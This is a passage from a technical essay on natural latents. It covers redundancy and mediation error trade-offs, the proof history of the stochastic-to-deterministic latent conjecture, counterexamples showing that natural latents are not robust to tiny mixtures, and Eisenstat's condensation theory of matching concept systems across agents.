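A latent can reduce its redundancy errors by leaving some dependence unexplained. Let *r* be the correlation that remains between the readings once the latent is known, so that m = −½ log₂(1 − r²). One can build such a latent by letting the two thermometers' noise have correlation *r* instead of being independent. The error for each view is then

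½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)).

No latent with the same mediation error can do better for both views, even if it isn't Gaussian. This follows from a 2021 result by Sula and Gastpar, who solved the version of Wyner's problem in which the latent may leave a fixed amount of dependence unexplained. They found that the latent must carry at least ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)(1 − r)/((1 − ρ)(1 + r))] bits. Substituting this bound into the sum rule gives the formula above.

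For ρ = 0.9, where the readings share 1.20 bits, the trade-off looks like this:

| Correlation left unexplained | Mediation error (bits) | Smallest redundancy error per view (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0 |

The first increase in unexplained information gives by far the largest reduction in redundancy error per bit. Leaving 0.07 bits unexplained, about 6% of the shared information, reduces the error by about 40%. The last row is a constant latent, which explains nothing.

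The largest of the three errors is smallest when all three are equal, which happens at r = ρ/(1 + ρ). Each error is then ½ log₂((1 + ρ)²/(1 + 2ρ)), which is 0.18 bits at ρ = 0.9 and approaches ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits, as ρ approaches 1. So for two almost identical thermometers, no latent has all three errors below about 0.21 bits.

At ρ = 1, all of these limits drop suddenly to zero, because the readings are the same number and that number is an exact natural latent. The limits don't fall gradually to zero as the thermometers become more alike, because bits measure precision relative to the noise. If two thermometers differ only in the sixth decimal place, a second reading still improves the estimate of that decimal place, and it stops helping only when the readings never differ.

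### How much half a bit matters

The half bit also arises for distributions other than bell curves. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll the same die and record only whether each roll is a six. They start with a uniform prior over the probability of a six. That probability explains all the dependence between their records, so the mediation error is zero. The redundancy error is how much Bob's rolls would add to Alice's knowledge of the probability. This error is 0.20 bits with one roll each, 0.42 with ten, 0.49 with a hundred, and 0.499 with a thousand.

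Adding Bob's record to Alice's always doubles her sample, which halves the variance of her estimate when the sample is large. The same holds for the parameters of most standard statistical models. If Alice and Bob record every face, there are five free probabilities, so the error approaches 2.5 bits, half a bit for each. This argument confirms the half-bit error for only one latent, the true probability. Some other complete explanation of the rolls might still have a smaller error.

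At ρ = 0.9999, the hidden temperature carries about 7.1 bits of information about the two readings, and Alice gets all but half a bit of that from her own thermometer. The missing half bit is only some precision in the last digit that either thermometer can resolve, so for most uses of the word "temperature", she and Bob have the same concept.

The limits also apply only when a single latent must both explain the dependence and be readable from either view. The central theorem on mappings requires the first of Bob's latent and the second of Alice's. Suppose Alice's concept is whether her reading is above average. At ρ = 0.9999, Bob's reading falls on the other side of the average only about 0.45% of the time, so it leaves at most 0.042 bits of uncertainty about her concept. Any latent of Bob's that fully explains the dependence must then determine her concept to within 0.042 bits. Her concept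 captures at most 1 of the 6.1 bits that the readings share, so it is a poor natural latent, but Alice can still recover it from Bob's model.

Noise therefore harms fine-grained concepts the most. Alice can lower the redundancy error by making her concept coarser, but that leaves more for other concepts to explain.

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The Gaussian latents above are stochastic, which is a problem for the guarantee because Alice can't expect to find her own latent's private randomness inside Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell came to regard their earlier results on stochastic latents as much less satisfying for this reason. But stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, since one can search for three variables, each of which accounts for the dependence between the other two. It would therefore help to know that a good deterministic latent exists wherever a good stochastic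 one does.

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggested an everyday example. A bathroom's temperature might affect both whether the mirror fogs and whether someone gets goose pimples. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature, but if both appear below roughly the same temperature, either one shows whether the room is colder than that.

Getting from a stochastic latent to a deterministic one is harder in other cases. In an example that accompanies *$500 Bounty Problem*, a coin with its exact bias written on a label is tossed in two batches of 200. The full label is an approximate stochastic latent, and the proposed deterministic latent is the label's first binary digit, which shows whether the coin favours heads. Either batch nearly always reveals that digit, so it is redundant. But if every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches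 share about 2.7 bits of information, and one binary digit can explain at most 1 of them. The digit therefore has a mediation error of at least 1.7 bits, while the full label has no mediation error and a redundancy error of about half a bit for each batch. A good deterministic latent has to balance the two kinds of error, and it wasn't obvious that one always exists.

Wentworth and Lorell offered the bounty in April 2025 and published their own proof that August. It had three steps:

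1. Replace the latent with a new one, drawn at random from the old latent's distribution given X1 alone. X2 then has nothing to add to X1, so one redundancy error is exactly zero.
2. Adjust the new latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another.
3. Merge all values of the latent that could occur with the same value of X1. What remains is a function of X1.

They bounded the final errors at about nine times the original ones. The weak point was the redrawing in step 1. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell had argued that it increases the errors only by a small factor. Their argument used an approximation of the KL divergence that works when two distributions give each outcome nearly the same probability. It can fail for very rare outcomes, because one tiny probability can still be many times another.

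Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the mistake that October, after about 20 hours of working through the proof, hoping to improve it. They spent several more days making sure, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). Their first numerical counterexamples looked like rounding errors. With Lorell's help, they then found cases in which redrawing the latent multiplies the error by an arbitrarily large factor. These cases invalidated the proof, but the conjecture could still be true.

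Two weeks later, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) repaired the redrawing step by measuring error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measure is symmetric between two distributions and equals the average number of bits that one sample gives about which of them it came from. Under it, no error after redrawing exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. The result didn't restore the August theorem, because the rest of the theory uses KL divergence, and Lorell was unsure whether to switch all of it.

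Harwood and Gillen looked for evidence about the original conjecture instead. A constant and a copy of X1 are always available as deterministic latents. The constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X1; X2). The copy mediates perfectly and has a single redundancy error, H(X1 | X2). For two fair bits, the better of these latents has a total error of at most half a bit, reached when the bits differ about 11% of the time. Harwood and Gillen used computer searches to compare the best deterministic latents with the best stochastic ones. For observables with two possible values, the deterministic total error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic total error. For three possible values, the highest reliable ratios were about 1.79. They came close to a proof for two fair bits, but their searches became unreliable for larger tables.

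Constants and copies are not enough to prove the general case. Suppose X1 and X2 are strings of 2*k* random bits that match in the first half and are independent in the second. The matching half is an exact natural latent, but a constant has an error of *k* bits, and so does a copy of either string. A general proof therefore requires finding the blocks, or something close to them, in any table of probabilities.

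Lorell's computer-checked proof settled the conjecture in August 2026. A researcher who had already written a separate formal statement of the conjecture adapted Lorell's proof to it, so the computer is unlikely to have checked a subtly different claim. Others have since extended the result to any number of observables, with a factor that depends on that number. For two observables, the best possible factor lies between 1.948 and 96.

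The theorem limits the sum of the three errors, but a stronger version, in which the mediation error also can't rise when a deterministic latent replaces a stochastic one, is false. A counterexample uses two fair bits that differ 10% of the time and a latent that reveals X1 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and redundancy errors that total only 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a slightly larger mediation error, 0.531 bits, which is all the information the two bits share. Any other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as much as the stochastic latent's. If the mediation error may rise by 0.005 bits, a constant satisfies the stronger version here. The failure matters less when the stochastic latent's total error is small, because the theorem then keeps each of the deterministic latent's errors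 small.

For noisy continuous quantities, whether the theorem is useful depends on the size of the factor. With two nearly identical Gaussian readings, the best stochastic latent has a total error of about 0.62 bits, and no deterministic latent can have less. If the true factor is close to 2, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most about 1.2 bits once the readings are rounded finely enough. The proved factor of 96 guarantees only that the error is at most about 60 bits, and a constant latent does better than that unless the readings share more than 60 bits of information.

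## What fails when predictions agree only nearly

Every result so far assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but not in this agreement, and Wentworth has said that the theorems can fail without it. This is a serious gap, because a much more capable predictor will usually predict slightly better from the same data.

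*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) gives a counterexample that rules out a bound like the others for predictions that only nearly agree. Even if the divergence between the agents' predictions is at most ε, their natural latents need not contain the same information to within any modest multiple of ε.

### A channel that either copies or scrambles

Suppose someone sends a random million-bit message, X1, through a channel, and X2 is the message received. If the channel works, X2 is an exact copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 consists of random bits independent of X1. When the channel is certain to work, the message itself is an exact natural latent. When it is certain to be broken, there is no dependence to explain, so an empty latent, which has only one possible value, is exactly natural.

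Alice is almost sure that the channel works. She thinks the probability that it is broken is 2^-50, about one in a quadrillion. Bob gives that same probability to the channel working.

Despite these small doubts, both latents are almost perfectly natural, even though Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's is empty. Alice's latent is X1, which mediates exactly. X2 determines it unless the channel is broken, in which case a million bits are missing, so the redundancy error is about 1,000,000 × 2^-50 bits, just under a billionth of a bit. Bob's latent is perfectly redundant but leaves just under a billionth of a bit of dependence between X1 and X2 unexplained.

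Their predictions diverge by about 50 bits in either direction. If the channel works, Alice gives the observed pair of messages about 2^50 times the probability Bob does, and if the channel is broken, the ratio is reversed. Either agent would need about 50 bits of evidence to adopt the other's view.

Fifty bits is small only compared with a million. The first 60 bits of one message would nearly always settle which agent is right. Each bit that arrives intact doubles Bob's odds that the channel works, so 60 would bring him to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The first altered bit would make Alice certain that the channel is broken. Few people would say these two nearly agree, and Wentworth himself calls the two distributions intuitively very different.

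Still, the gap between the latents can grow exponentially with the divergence. If the agents' doubts shrink to 2^-100 and the channel carries 2^50 bits, the divergence only doubles to 100 bits. The latents then differ by a quadrillion bits, and their errors are even smaller than before. The noisy bit in the previous section is a related but milder example. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) calls its loss of exact common information "essentially the tiny-mixtures problem", although the noisy bit still has an approximate latent.

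### A version with a small divergence

A change to one number gives a similar failure between agents who really do make similar predictions. Suppose both think that the channel is almost certainly broken. Alice gives a working channel a probability of 0.001, and Bob still gives it 2^-50. The rest follows from the definitions:

1. **Divergence.** Comparing the two messages reveals whether the channel works, apart from a negligible chance that random bits match. The divergence of Alice's distribution from Bob's is therefore 0.001 × log₂(0.001/2^-50) + 0.999 × log₂(0.999/(1 − 2^-50)). The first term is 0.0400 and the second is −0.0014, so the total is about 0.039 bits.
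2. **Bob's latent.** His distribution is the same as before. The empty latent is still perfectly redundant and still has a mediation error of less than a billionth of a bit.
3. **Alice's mediation error.** Her latent is now the message if the channel works and a blank if it doesn't. Given a message, both observables are fixed. Given a blank, they are independent. The latent mediates exactly.
4. **Alice's redundancy error.** If she sees only X1, she doesn't know whether her latent is X1 or a blank. The entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability 0.001 is 0.011 bits, and the same is true if she sees only X2.
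5. **Content.** One time in a thousand, the latent holds a million bits. On average it carries about 1,000 bits.

Bob's latent has only one value, so it leaves all 1,000 bits of Alice's latent undetermined.

| | Original version | Small-divergence version |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability that the channel works | 1 − 2^-50 | 0.001 |
| Bob's probability that it works | 2^-50 | 2^-50 |
| Divergence of Alice's distribution from Bob's | 50 bits | 0.039 bits |
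| Divergence of Bob's distribution from Alice's | 50 bits | 0.0014 bits |
| Largest difference in probability for any event | nearly 1 | 0.001 |
| Largest error of Bob's latent | under 10^-9 bits | under 10^-9 bits |
| Largest error of Alice's latent | under 10^-9 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Content of Alice's latent | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

These agents would be hard to tell apart by their predictions. Suppose the channel works or fails independently for each message. Five hundred scrambled messages in a row would favour Bob by odds of less than two to one. A single intact message would favour Alice by more than a trillion to one, but even she expects only one message in a thousand to arrive intact.

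A wider channel makes the gap larger while adding little divergence. If each message has a billion bits and Bob's probability is 2^-60, his latent is as natural as before and the divergence rises only to 0.049 bits, but Alice's latent carries a million bits on average.

### When near agreement is enough

The central theorem still holds if one uses Alice's probabilities throughout. Under her probabilities, Bob's empty latent leaves almost 1,000 bits of dependence unexplained. Adding twice her redundancy error gives a bound of 1,000.01 bits on the uncertainty about her latent, which equals the actual uncertainty.

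The trouble comes from judging Bob's latent by Bob's probabilities. When the channel works, the empty latent fails to explain a million bits. Bob weights that failure by 2^-50 and gets an expected error of less than a billionth of a bit, while Alice weights it by 0.001 and gets 1,000 bits. Her probability that the channel works is more than a trillion times his, but the case is so rare that it adds only a few hundredths of a bit to the divergence.

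If Bob's latent mediates exactly, mediation doesn't fail even in cases to which he assigns low probability. Wentworth and Lorell's Factorization Transfer lemma covers this situation. If one distribution has a pattern of independence exactly, and the divergence of a second distribution from it is *d* bits, then the second has the same pattern with an error of at most *d* bits. This is because *d* is the sum of that error and a remainder that can't be negative.

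The lemma extends the central theorem to agents whose predictions differ:

1. Draw X1 and X2 from Alice's distribution, and let Bob infer his latent M from them with his own model.
2. Compare the result with Bob's own distribution over X1, X2 and M. The step from observables to latent is the same in both, so the divergence is just the *d* bits between the agents' predictions.
3. M mediates exactly in Bob's distribution. By the lemma, its mediation error in the new one is at most *d*.
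4. The central theorem then bounds the uncertainty about Alice's latent R:

H(R | M) ≤ d + 2ε_red.

In the original channel example, any exact mediator of Bob's would leave at most about 50 of Alice's million bits unknown. In the small-divergence version, it would leave at most 0.061 bits of uncertainty about her latent. For instance, if Bob stored all of X1, the uncertainty would be 0.011 bits.

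The bound is also useful for ordinary differences of opinion. In the earlier example of Carol's two batches of coin flips, suppose Bob's prior matches the urn that starts with two balls of each kind. This prior makes biases near one half somewhat more likely than Carol's uniform prior does. Over all 2,000 flips, Carol's predictions diverge from Bob's by about 0.30 bits. Bob's latent is the bias, which mediates exactly. The bound on the uncertainty about Carol's first median therefore rises from 0.12 bits to about 0.41, still well below the median's 1 bit. The actual uncertainty stays near 0.04 bits, because 2,000 flips outweigh the difference between the priors.

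### Rare cases

Near agreement is therefore enough when Bob's explanation is complete even for events he considers almost impossible. If the explanation is complete only on average, by his own estimate, near agreement may not be enough.

Measuring concepts in bits also makes rare cases count heavily. In the small-divergence version, all 1,000 bits come from the 0.1% of cases where Alice's latent isn't blank. Someone who always guessed "blank" would be right the other 99.9% of the time.

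A guarantee about how often guesses are right holds up much better under small disagreements. Suppose Alice can guess her concept from either observable alone with an error rate of at most *e*, and the agents' probabilities for any event differ by at most δ. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, some rule guesses her concept from his latent with an error rate of at most 3*e* + 2δ. Alice's two guesses match at least 1 − 2*e* of the time by her probabilities, and so at least 1 − 2*e* − δ of the time by Bob's. Given his latent, the two guesses are independent, so they can't match more often than her guess from X1 takes its most likely value. The rule is to guess that value, which by Bob's probabilities matches her guess from X1 at least 1 − 2*e* − δ of the time. Switching back to Alice's probabilities adds at most another δ to the error rate, and going from her guess to the concept itself adds at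 most another *e*.

For the channel, *e* and δ are both 0.001, which gives a limit of 0.5%. Bob's mediation error adds about 0.002%. But the rule is always wrong when the channel works, so a low overall error rate doesn't help someone who needs the concept only in those cases.

### Other measures and other latents

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of agreement, since it can be modest for distributions that look nothing alike. Wentworth is reluctant to give up KL divergence because it fits with the rest of information theory and with thermodynamics, which he hopes to connect to natural latents. The small-divergence version of the example also shows that switching to another measure of average closeness wouldn't be enough. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Lorell used in 2025 to repair a different step of the theory, is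 only 0.0005 bits between these two agents. To rule out the example, a measure would have to be sensitive to the trillionfold ratio between the probabilities the agents assign to a working channel.

One reader proposed judging closeness by decisions instead. People want concepts in order to act, so two distributions could count as close if they lead to similar policies. This measure would have to cover predictions about interventions as well as passive observation. For the channel, whether the distributions count as close would depend on the stakes. Alice might send an important message on a one-in-a-thousand chance, while Bob would not send it.

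Another repair is to keep the measure and change the latents. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a standard construction that redraws each observable from its distribution given the others and uses the redrawn values as the latent. If any latent comes close to being natural, this one comes nearly as close.

In the original channel example, Alice's redrawn values are almost always copies of the message, and Bob's are almost always random noise. Their latents still differ by about a million bits. But Bob's construction includes a small chance of copying the message, and Alice's a small chance of noise, so each model has an interpretation for values typical of the other. Wentworth estimates that the agents' conclusions about X1 and X2, given the latent's value, differ by about 100 bits on average.

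In July 2024 he added a general bound to the essay. With *n* observables, the expected divergence between the agents' conclusions is at most *n* + 1 times the divergence between their predictions. The divergence between the original predictions counts once, and each redrawn observable adds at most the same amount again. For the two observables here, the bound is about 150 bits in the original version and 0.12 bits in the small-divergence version.

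Wentworth calls the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of observables. The factor in the bound is 1,001 for 1,000 separate die rolls, but only 3 if the rolls are grouped into two batches of 500. He expects a better proof could tighten the bound. The current proof also includes the agents' disagreement about how often each value of the latent occurs, which is usually much larger than the quantity he wants to bound.

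The result also doesn't establish a mapping between Alice's latent and Bob's. If Alice gives Bob a value of her latent, he will draw nearly the same conclusions from it as she does. But his latent will almost never contain her message, and nothing in the argument forces him to build one that does.

### Latents that survive a change of odds

One can also require a latent to stay natural when the probabilities of the underlying hypotheses change. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution...* (2024) studies this requirement. It began with the question of what makes a marker's redness and a car's redness the same concept.

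Suppose a predictor's distribution is a weighted average of several hypotheses, and a latent is natural over that average with error ε. If small changes in the weights don't change the error, the latent is also natural under each hypothesis separately, with error at most ε/α for a hypothesis with weight α. The proof needs this condition only for mediation. The redundancy bound holds without it because the average's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of the hypotheses' redundancy errors.

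A reader gave an example that the essay's author endorsed. A trading firm averages several models of share prices and finds that one set of "market factors" accounts for the links between shares. If this remains true however the firm weights the models, every model must take those factors into account. If one model produced random prices, the result would not hold when the firm changed the weights.

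Bob's empty latent fails this test. Its mediation error is negligible at his own weight of 2^-50, but it is 1,000 bits at a weight of 0.001 and about half a million bits at one half. Alice's latent, which is the message or a blank, mediates exactly at every weight, and its redundancy error never exceeds 1 bit. If both agents required robustness, Bob would therefore need something like Alice's concept, even though he expects it to be blank almost every time.

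The bound weakens quickly as hypotheses become less likely. At a weight of 2^-50, it multiplies the error by about a quadrillion, so an error of a billionth of a bit allows an error of about a million bits. The agents must also agree on which hypotheses to reweight. The split between working and broken channels is obvious, but two very different minds might not divide the possibilities the same way.

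### Removing the disagreement

Two further proposals avoid comparing the agents' distributions. In the first, both agents look for latents that are natural under the environment's true distribution, which restores exact agreement by definition. But neither agent can observe the whole distribution, and the 2024 essay only sketches how such a theory might deal with that.

The second uses the lengths of computer programs in place of probabilities. It draws on Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which considers every program that could have produced its data and favours the shortest. The observables are now particular strings of data, and a latent is a string that forms part of their description. A mediating latent is part of a nearly shortest description of all the data together, and a redundant latent is part of a nearly shortest description of each piece separately. A short program can then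 compute any redundant latent from any mediating one. The program's length depends on how closely these conditions hold and on a term that grows with the logarithm of the data's complexity.

Wentworth has pointed to this version as a partial way around the robustness problem. A reader doubted this because both agents are certain to observe the same data, which builds agreement on observables into the set-up. The agents may still differ in background knowledge, but this adds some program length.

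The channel example supports this doubt. Suppose both agents have seen the same random million-bit string go in and come out. A nearly shortest description contains the string once, but an empty latent would require it twice, so Bob's empty latent no longer mediates, whatever odds he gave beforehand. But he has now seen the message arrive intact, which would also have changed his mind in the ordinary version. The algorithmic theorem therefore covers how two agents describe shared data, and leaves open what happens when their predictions about unseen data differ slightly.

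### Whether small evidence should change concepts

Several readers questioned whether the failure was a problem at all. One imagined an experiment that decides between two rival theories of brain activity. A short paper reporting the result could rightly change how researchers divide the brain into parts. The number of bits needed to convince a researcher also depends on whether the raw data, the published method, or just the abstract and the authors' names are enough. On this view, the size of an update has no fixed relation to the size of the change in concepts. Another reader compared such changes to phase transitions and said we should expect them in any theory of this kind, but hoped they would be rare.

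This defence fits the original example well, because Alice and Bob reach opposite conclusions about the channel and can reasonably use different concepts. It fits the small-divergence version less well, since both are then nearly certain that the channel is broken, yet one still has a concept that the other lacks.

The small-divergence version of the example needs only one rare kind of event that one agent takes seriously and the other all but rules out. A single unusual experience could create that difference between two people. The doubt about whether realistic agents differ enough concerned a larger difference, where each agent is almost certain that the other is wrong. Somewhat different training data, or the difference between a language model's text and a person's experience, need not produce that. Trained neural networks can also have very different internal representations even when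 the KL divergence between their outputs is small.

A more constructive reply is that a sensible agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis, as people usually do when weighing incompatible hypotheses, rather than derive one latent from the whole mixture. For the channel, the agent would use the message under one hypothesis and nothing under the other, which together make up Alice's latent. If Bob did the same, his latent would mediate exactly, the transfer bound would apply, and Alice could recover her concept from his model. But this works only for concepts that belong to hypotheses Bob still keeps. A predictor with limited memory has little reason to reserve space for a million-bit message that it expects to arrive intact once in a quadrillion attempts.

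## Worlds with many concepts at once

The central theorem treats everything in Bob's model as one latent. It guarantees that Alice can find her concept somewhere in his model, but it doesn't show where. A single latent also fits poorly when different parts of the world have different things in common. In the earlier example of three people who each see two of three coins, every pair has a natural latent, but the whole group has none.

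Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) compares whole systems of latents. It sorts the latents in each system by the observables they contribute to and gives conditions under which two systems must match part by part.

### Notebooks and tags

Abram Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), uses the example of an information desk with a set of notebooks, each tagged with every question it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched. With a single notebook for everything, the clerk must fetch all the text even for a small question, while one notebook per question repeats any shared material when a visitor asks two questions together. The best arrangement keeps shared material in its own notebook, tagged with exactly the questions that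 need it. Ordinary compression minimizes only the total length and may mix everything together. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), describes the advantage of condensation as "local relevance", since a typical question needs only a small part of the stored information.

In the probabilistic version, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents. Each latent is labeled with the set of observables it contributes to. The latents whose labels include an observable must together determine it. One latent is "above" another if its label includes every observable in the other's label and at least one more.

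The conditioned score of a set of observables is the sum, over every latent whose label overlaps the set, of the entropy that latent has left once the latents above it are known. Those higher latents are always included in the sum too, so a lower one needn't repeat their information. The overlapping latents together determine the observables in the set, so the score is never less than the set's joint entropy. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set.

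Jan Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary Condensation* (2026). A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two options in that topic. One word has 2 bits of entropy, two words have 3, and all three have 4. If the topic is a latent for all three words and each word has its own 1-bit latent, the scores are exactly 2, 3 and 4. Storing each word separately gives scores of 4 for two words and 6 for three, because the topic is counted once per word. If the topic's label leaves out the first word, that word needs its own copy of the topic, and the score is one bit too high for any set containing the first word and at least one other.

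The three people and their coins also have a perfect condensation, in which each coin is a latent labelled with the two people who see it. One person's view takes 2 bits to describe, and the combined view of two or all three people takes 3, as a perfect condensation requires.

### Four clusters of points

In a richer example, the observables are 36 points in a plane. They form four clusters of nine, arranged in two pairs. All the clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals.

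To keep the numbers simple, we leave out the shape for now and write each point's position in binary. The first eight bits locate its group, the next six locate its cluster within the group, and the last four locate the point within the cluster. One point takes 18 bits to describe. All 36 take 2 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 36 × 4 = 184 bits, because the locations of the 2 groups and 4 clusters are each written only once.

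Three models could generate these points with the same probabilities:

- A hierarchical model has a latent for each group's location, each cluster's location and each point's own place.
- An autoregressive model generates the points in order, each from all the earlier ones. The random choice behind an early point therefore contributes to every later point.
- A single-vector model draws one long random vector and computes all the points from it, as many image generators do.

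| Question | True entropy (bits) | Hierarchical | Autoregressive | Single vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 18 | 18 | 18 | 184 |
| First two points (same cluster) | 22 | 22 | 22 | 184 |
| Last point | 18 | 18 | 184 | 184 |
| First and last points (different groups) | 36 | 36 | 184 | 184 |
| All 36 points | 184 | 184 | 184 | 184 |

All three describe the whole data set equally well. The autoregressive model scores well only on questions about an unbroken run of points starting with the first, and the single vector scores well only on the question about the whole data set.

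Even the hierarchical model is imperfect because of the shape, which adds 1.58 bits to every score if the three shapes are equally likely. One point gives almost no evidence about the shape, so the score for a question about one point is nearly 1.58 bits too high. The excess shrinks for questions about more points, because the points together reveal the shape.

### When a perfect condensation exists

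The excess of the score over the true entropy has two parts: the uncertainty about the relevant latents that remains once the observables in the question are known, and any dependence among those latents that the latents above them don't explain. These play the same roles as the redundancy and mediation errors of a natural latent, respectively.

Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when both parts are zero everywhere. Every latent must be readable from each single observable in its label and, apart from its influence on the latents below it, must depend on the rest of the system only through the latents above it. For two observables, this requires an exact natural latent, so the slight noise that rules out an exact natural latent also rules out a perfect condensation.

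Demski points out that some distributions don't have one even approximately. Take two fair bits and a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three are independent, so no latent with more than one value can be read from each of them separately. But any two determine the third. If the three are stored separately, a question about all of them takes 3 bits, though together they have only 2 bits of entropy. If the first two bits are latents that also contribute to the third, every question gets the right score except the one about the third bit alone, which takes 2 bits instead of 1.

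### What two condensations have in common

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. Eisenstat's exact correspondence theorem shows that, for any label, Alice's latents with that label or a larger one together determine Bob's, and vice versa.

Individual latents need not match. In the earlier example with coins S, U and V, where X1 is (S, U) and X2 is (S, V), the shared latent is S. Alice's latent for X1 alone could be U, while Bob's could be whether U matches S. Both give perfect scores, yet neither latent carries any information about the other until S is known, and then each determines the other. Similarly, Alice could record a cluster's position on the plane and Bob its offset from the centre of the group. They would need the group's centre to translate between the two.

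The proof applies the argument behind the central theorem to one observable after another:

1. Take one of Alice's latents and any observable in its label. She can read the latent from that observable, and Bob's latents that contribute to the observable determine it. They therefore determine her latent too.
2. The same is true of a second observable in the label. Given Bob's latents that contribute to both observables, his latents for the first are independent of his latents for the second.
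3. By that argument, Bob's latents that contribute to both observables must determine Alice's latent.
4. Adding the other observables in the label one at a time leaves only those of Bob's latents that contribute to all of them.

As in the central theorem, this direction requires readability only of Alice's latent and independence only of Bob's system.

The approximate version, which Eisenstat calls the objectivity theorem, lets Alice use groups of observables instead of single ones. Suppose she can recover her latent from each of *m* groups with at most ε bits of uncertainty, and that at most δ bits of dependence remain each time she adds a group. Then those of Bob's latents that contribute to at least one observable in every group determine her latent to within *m*ε + (*m* − 1)δ bits.

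For example, Alice can't infer the shape of the clusters from one point, but she can estimate it from the 18 points in one group of clusters, and again from the other 18. If Bob uses the hierarchical model, the shape is his only latent that contributes to both halves, so the theorem identifies it. Larger groups of observables give Alice better estimates, but they also involve more of Bob's latents, which makes the match less specific.

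How much Alice can learn from the theorem about where to look depends on how Bob has organized his model. The autoregressive model's random choices can all be independent, so the theorem applies to it and guarantees that Alice can recover the location of the last cluster from the choices behind the first 28 points, taken together. For the single-vector model, the theorem guarantees only that she can recover the location from the vector, which she could have learned from the central theorem. A much stronger predictor might have either kind of model. Low scores would rule out both, but a predictor can make good predictions without having low scores.

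### Concepts that take many observations to see

Most everyday concepts can't be read from a single observation. In 2026, Eisenstat described a looser condition called almost perfect condensation, with three requirements:

1. The system has at most *s* latents that aren't constant.
2. Anyone who sees more than *k* of the observables in a latent's label can recover it with at most ε bits of uncertainty.
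3. Take two collections of latents, each including everything above its members. Given the latents common to both, at most ε bits of dependence remain between them.

Suppose, for example, that someone draws twenty dice from a bag of biased ones, then repeatedly throws two at a time and records only the sum. The bias of each die is a latent, labelled with all the throws that included that die. Each throw also needs its own latent for the randomness that remains once the biases are known. One sum is weak evidence about either die, but thousands of throws of a die with various others can reveal its bias quite precisely. If two dice were nearly always thrown together, however, their sums could reveal the two biases without showing which die had which.

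When both systems meet these requirements, the objectivity theorem gives a bound. Suppose one of Bob's latents misses more than *k* of the observables in the label of Alice's latent. She can then recover her latent from observables that his doesn't contribute to, so his isn't needed to determine hers. Ruling out all such latents takes at most *s* steps. Bob's remaining latents each contribute to all but at most *k* of the observables in her label, and together they determine her latent to within 2*s*ε bits.

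An almost perfect condensation is well separated if, for any two labels, at least one contains more than *k* observables that the other lacks, leaving aside latents for single observables. Eisenstat expects the strength of the match to depend on this property, although he hasn't yet published full theorems. If both systems have it, their latents should match one to one. If only Bob's has it, Alice's latents should fall into sets that match his latents one to one. If neither has it, a small set of Bob's latents should still determine each of Alice's, and vice versa.

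Low conditioned scores guarantee that a system meets the second and third requirements, but a system can meet all three and still have high scores. For example, the score for a question about one throw of the dice includes the full entropy of two biases, which a single sum hardly reveals.

### Different cuts through a random walk

A random walk illustrates the weakest kind of match. A walker takes 1,024 steps, each left or right at random, and the observables are the positions after each step. Given the position after any one step, the earlier positions are independent of the later ones.

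Alice uses the position at step 512 as a latent for the whole walk, the positions at steps 256 and 768 as latents for the two halves, and so on down to single steps. Bob also uses positions as latents, but he first splits the walk at step 400. He then splits the part after step 400 at step 700, the part from 400 to 700 at step 550, and the part from 400 to 550 at step 500. Both systems satisfy the independence condition exactly, and so would any other way of repeatedly splitting the walk.

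Alice's top latent, the position at step 512, has no counterpart among Bob's large-scale latents. Without information from Bob's latents, it has a standard deviation of about 23 steps and an entropy of about 5.5 bits. Knowing Bob's positions at steps 500 and 550 reduces these to about 3 steps and 2.6 bits, and cuts closer to step 512 would reduce them further. A few of Bob's latents therefore approximately determine each of Alice's, and a few of hers approximately determine each of his, but no one-to-one matching exists. This is still useful to Alice because she can look at a handful of Bob's latents instead of all thousand or so. Whether a stronger match is possible here is an open question.

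The walk is difficult because it has structure at every scale. A picture of a tree raises the same problem. One latent might describe the tree's position and overall shape, and others its branches. The tree latent is separate from a branch latent only if one can recover the overall shape from pixels outside that branch. This is easy for a twig, but a main limb is so much of the shape that the shape is uncertain without it, and information about the limb mixes into any description of the tree. The number of visible pixels is also a poor measure of how much one can infer about the tree, because a hundred pixels scattered over it reveal more than a hundred close together. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count *k* with a measure of coverage, such as whether every part of the tree is near some visible pixel.

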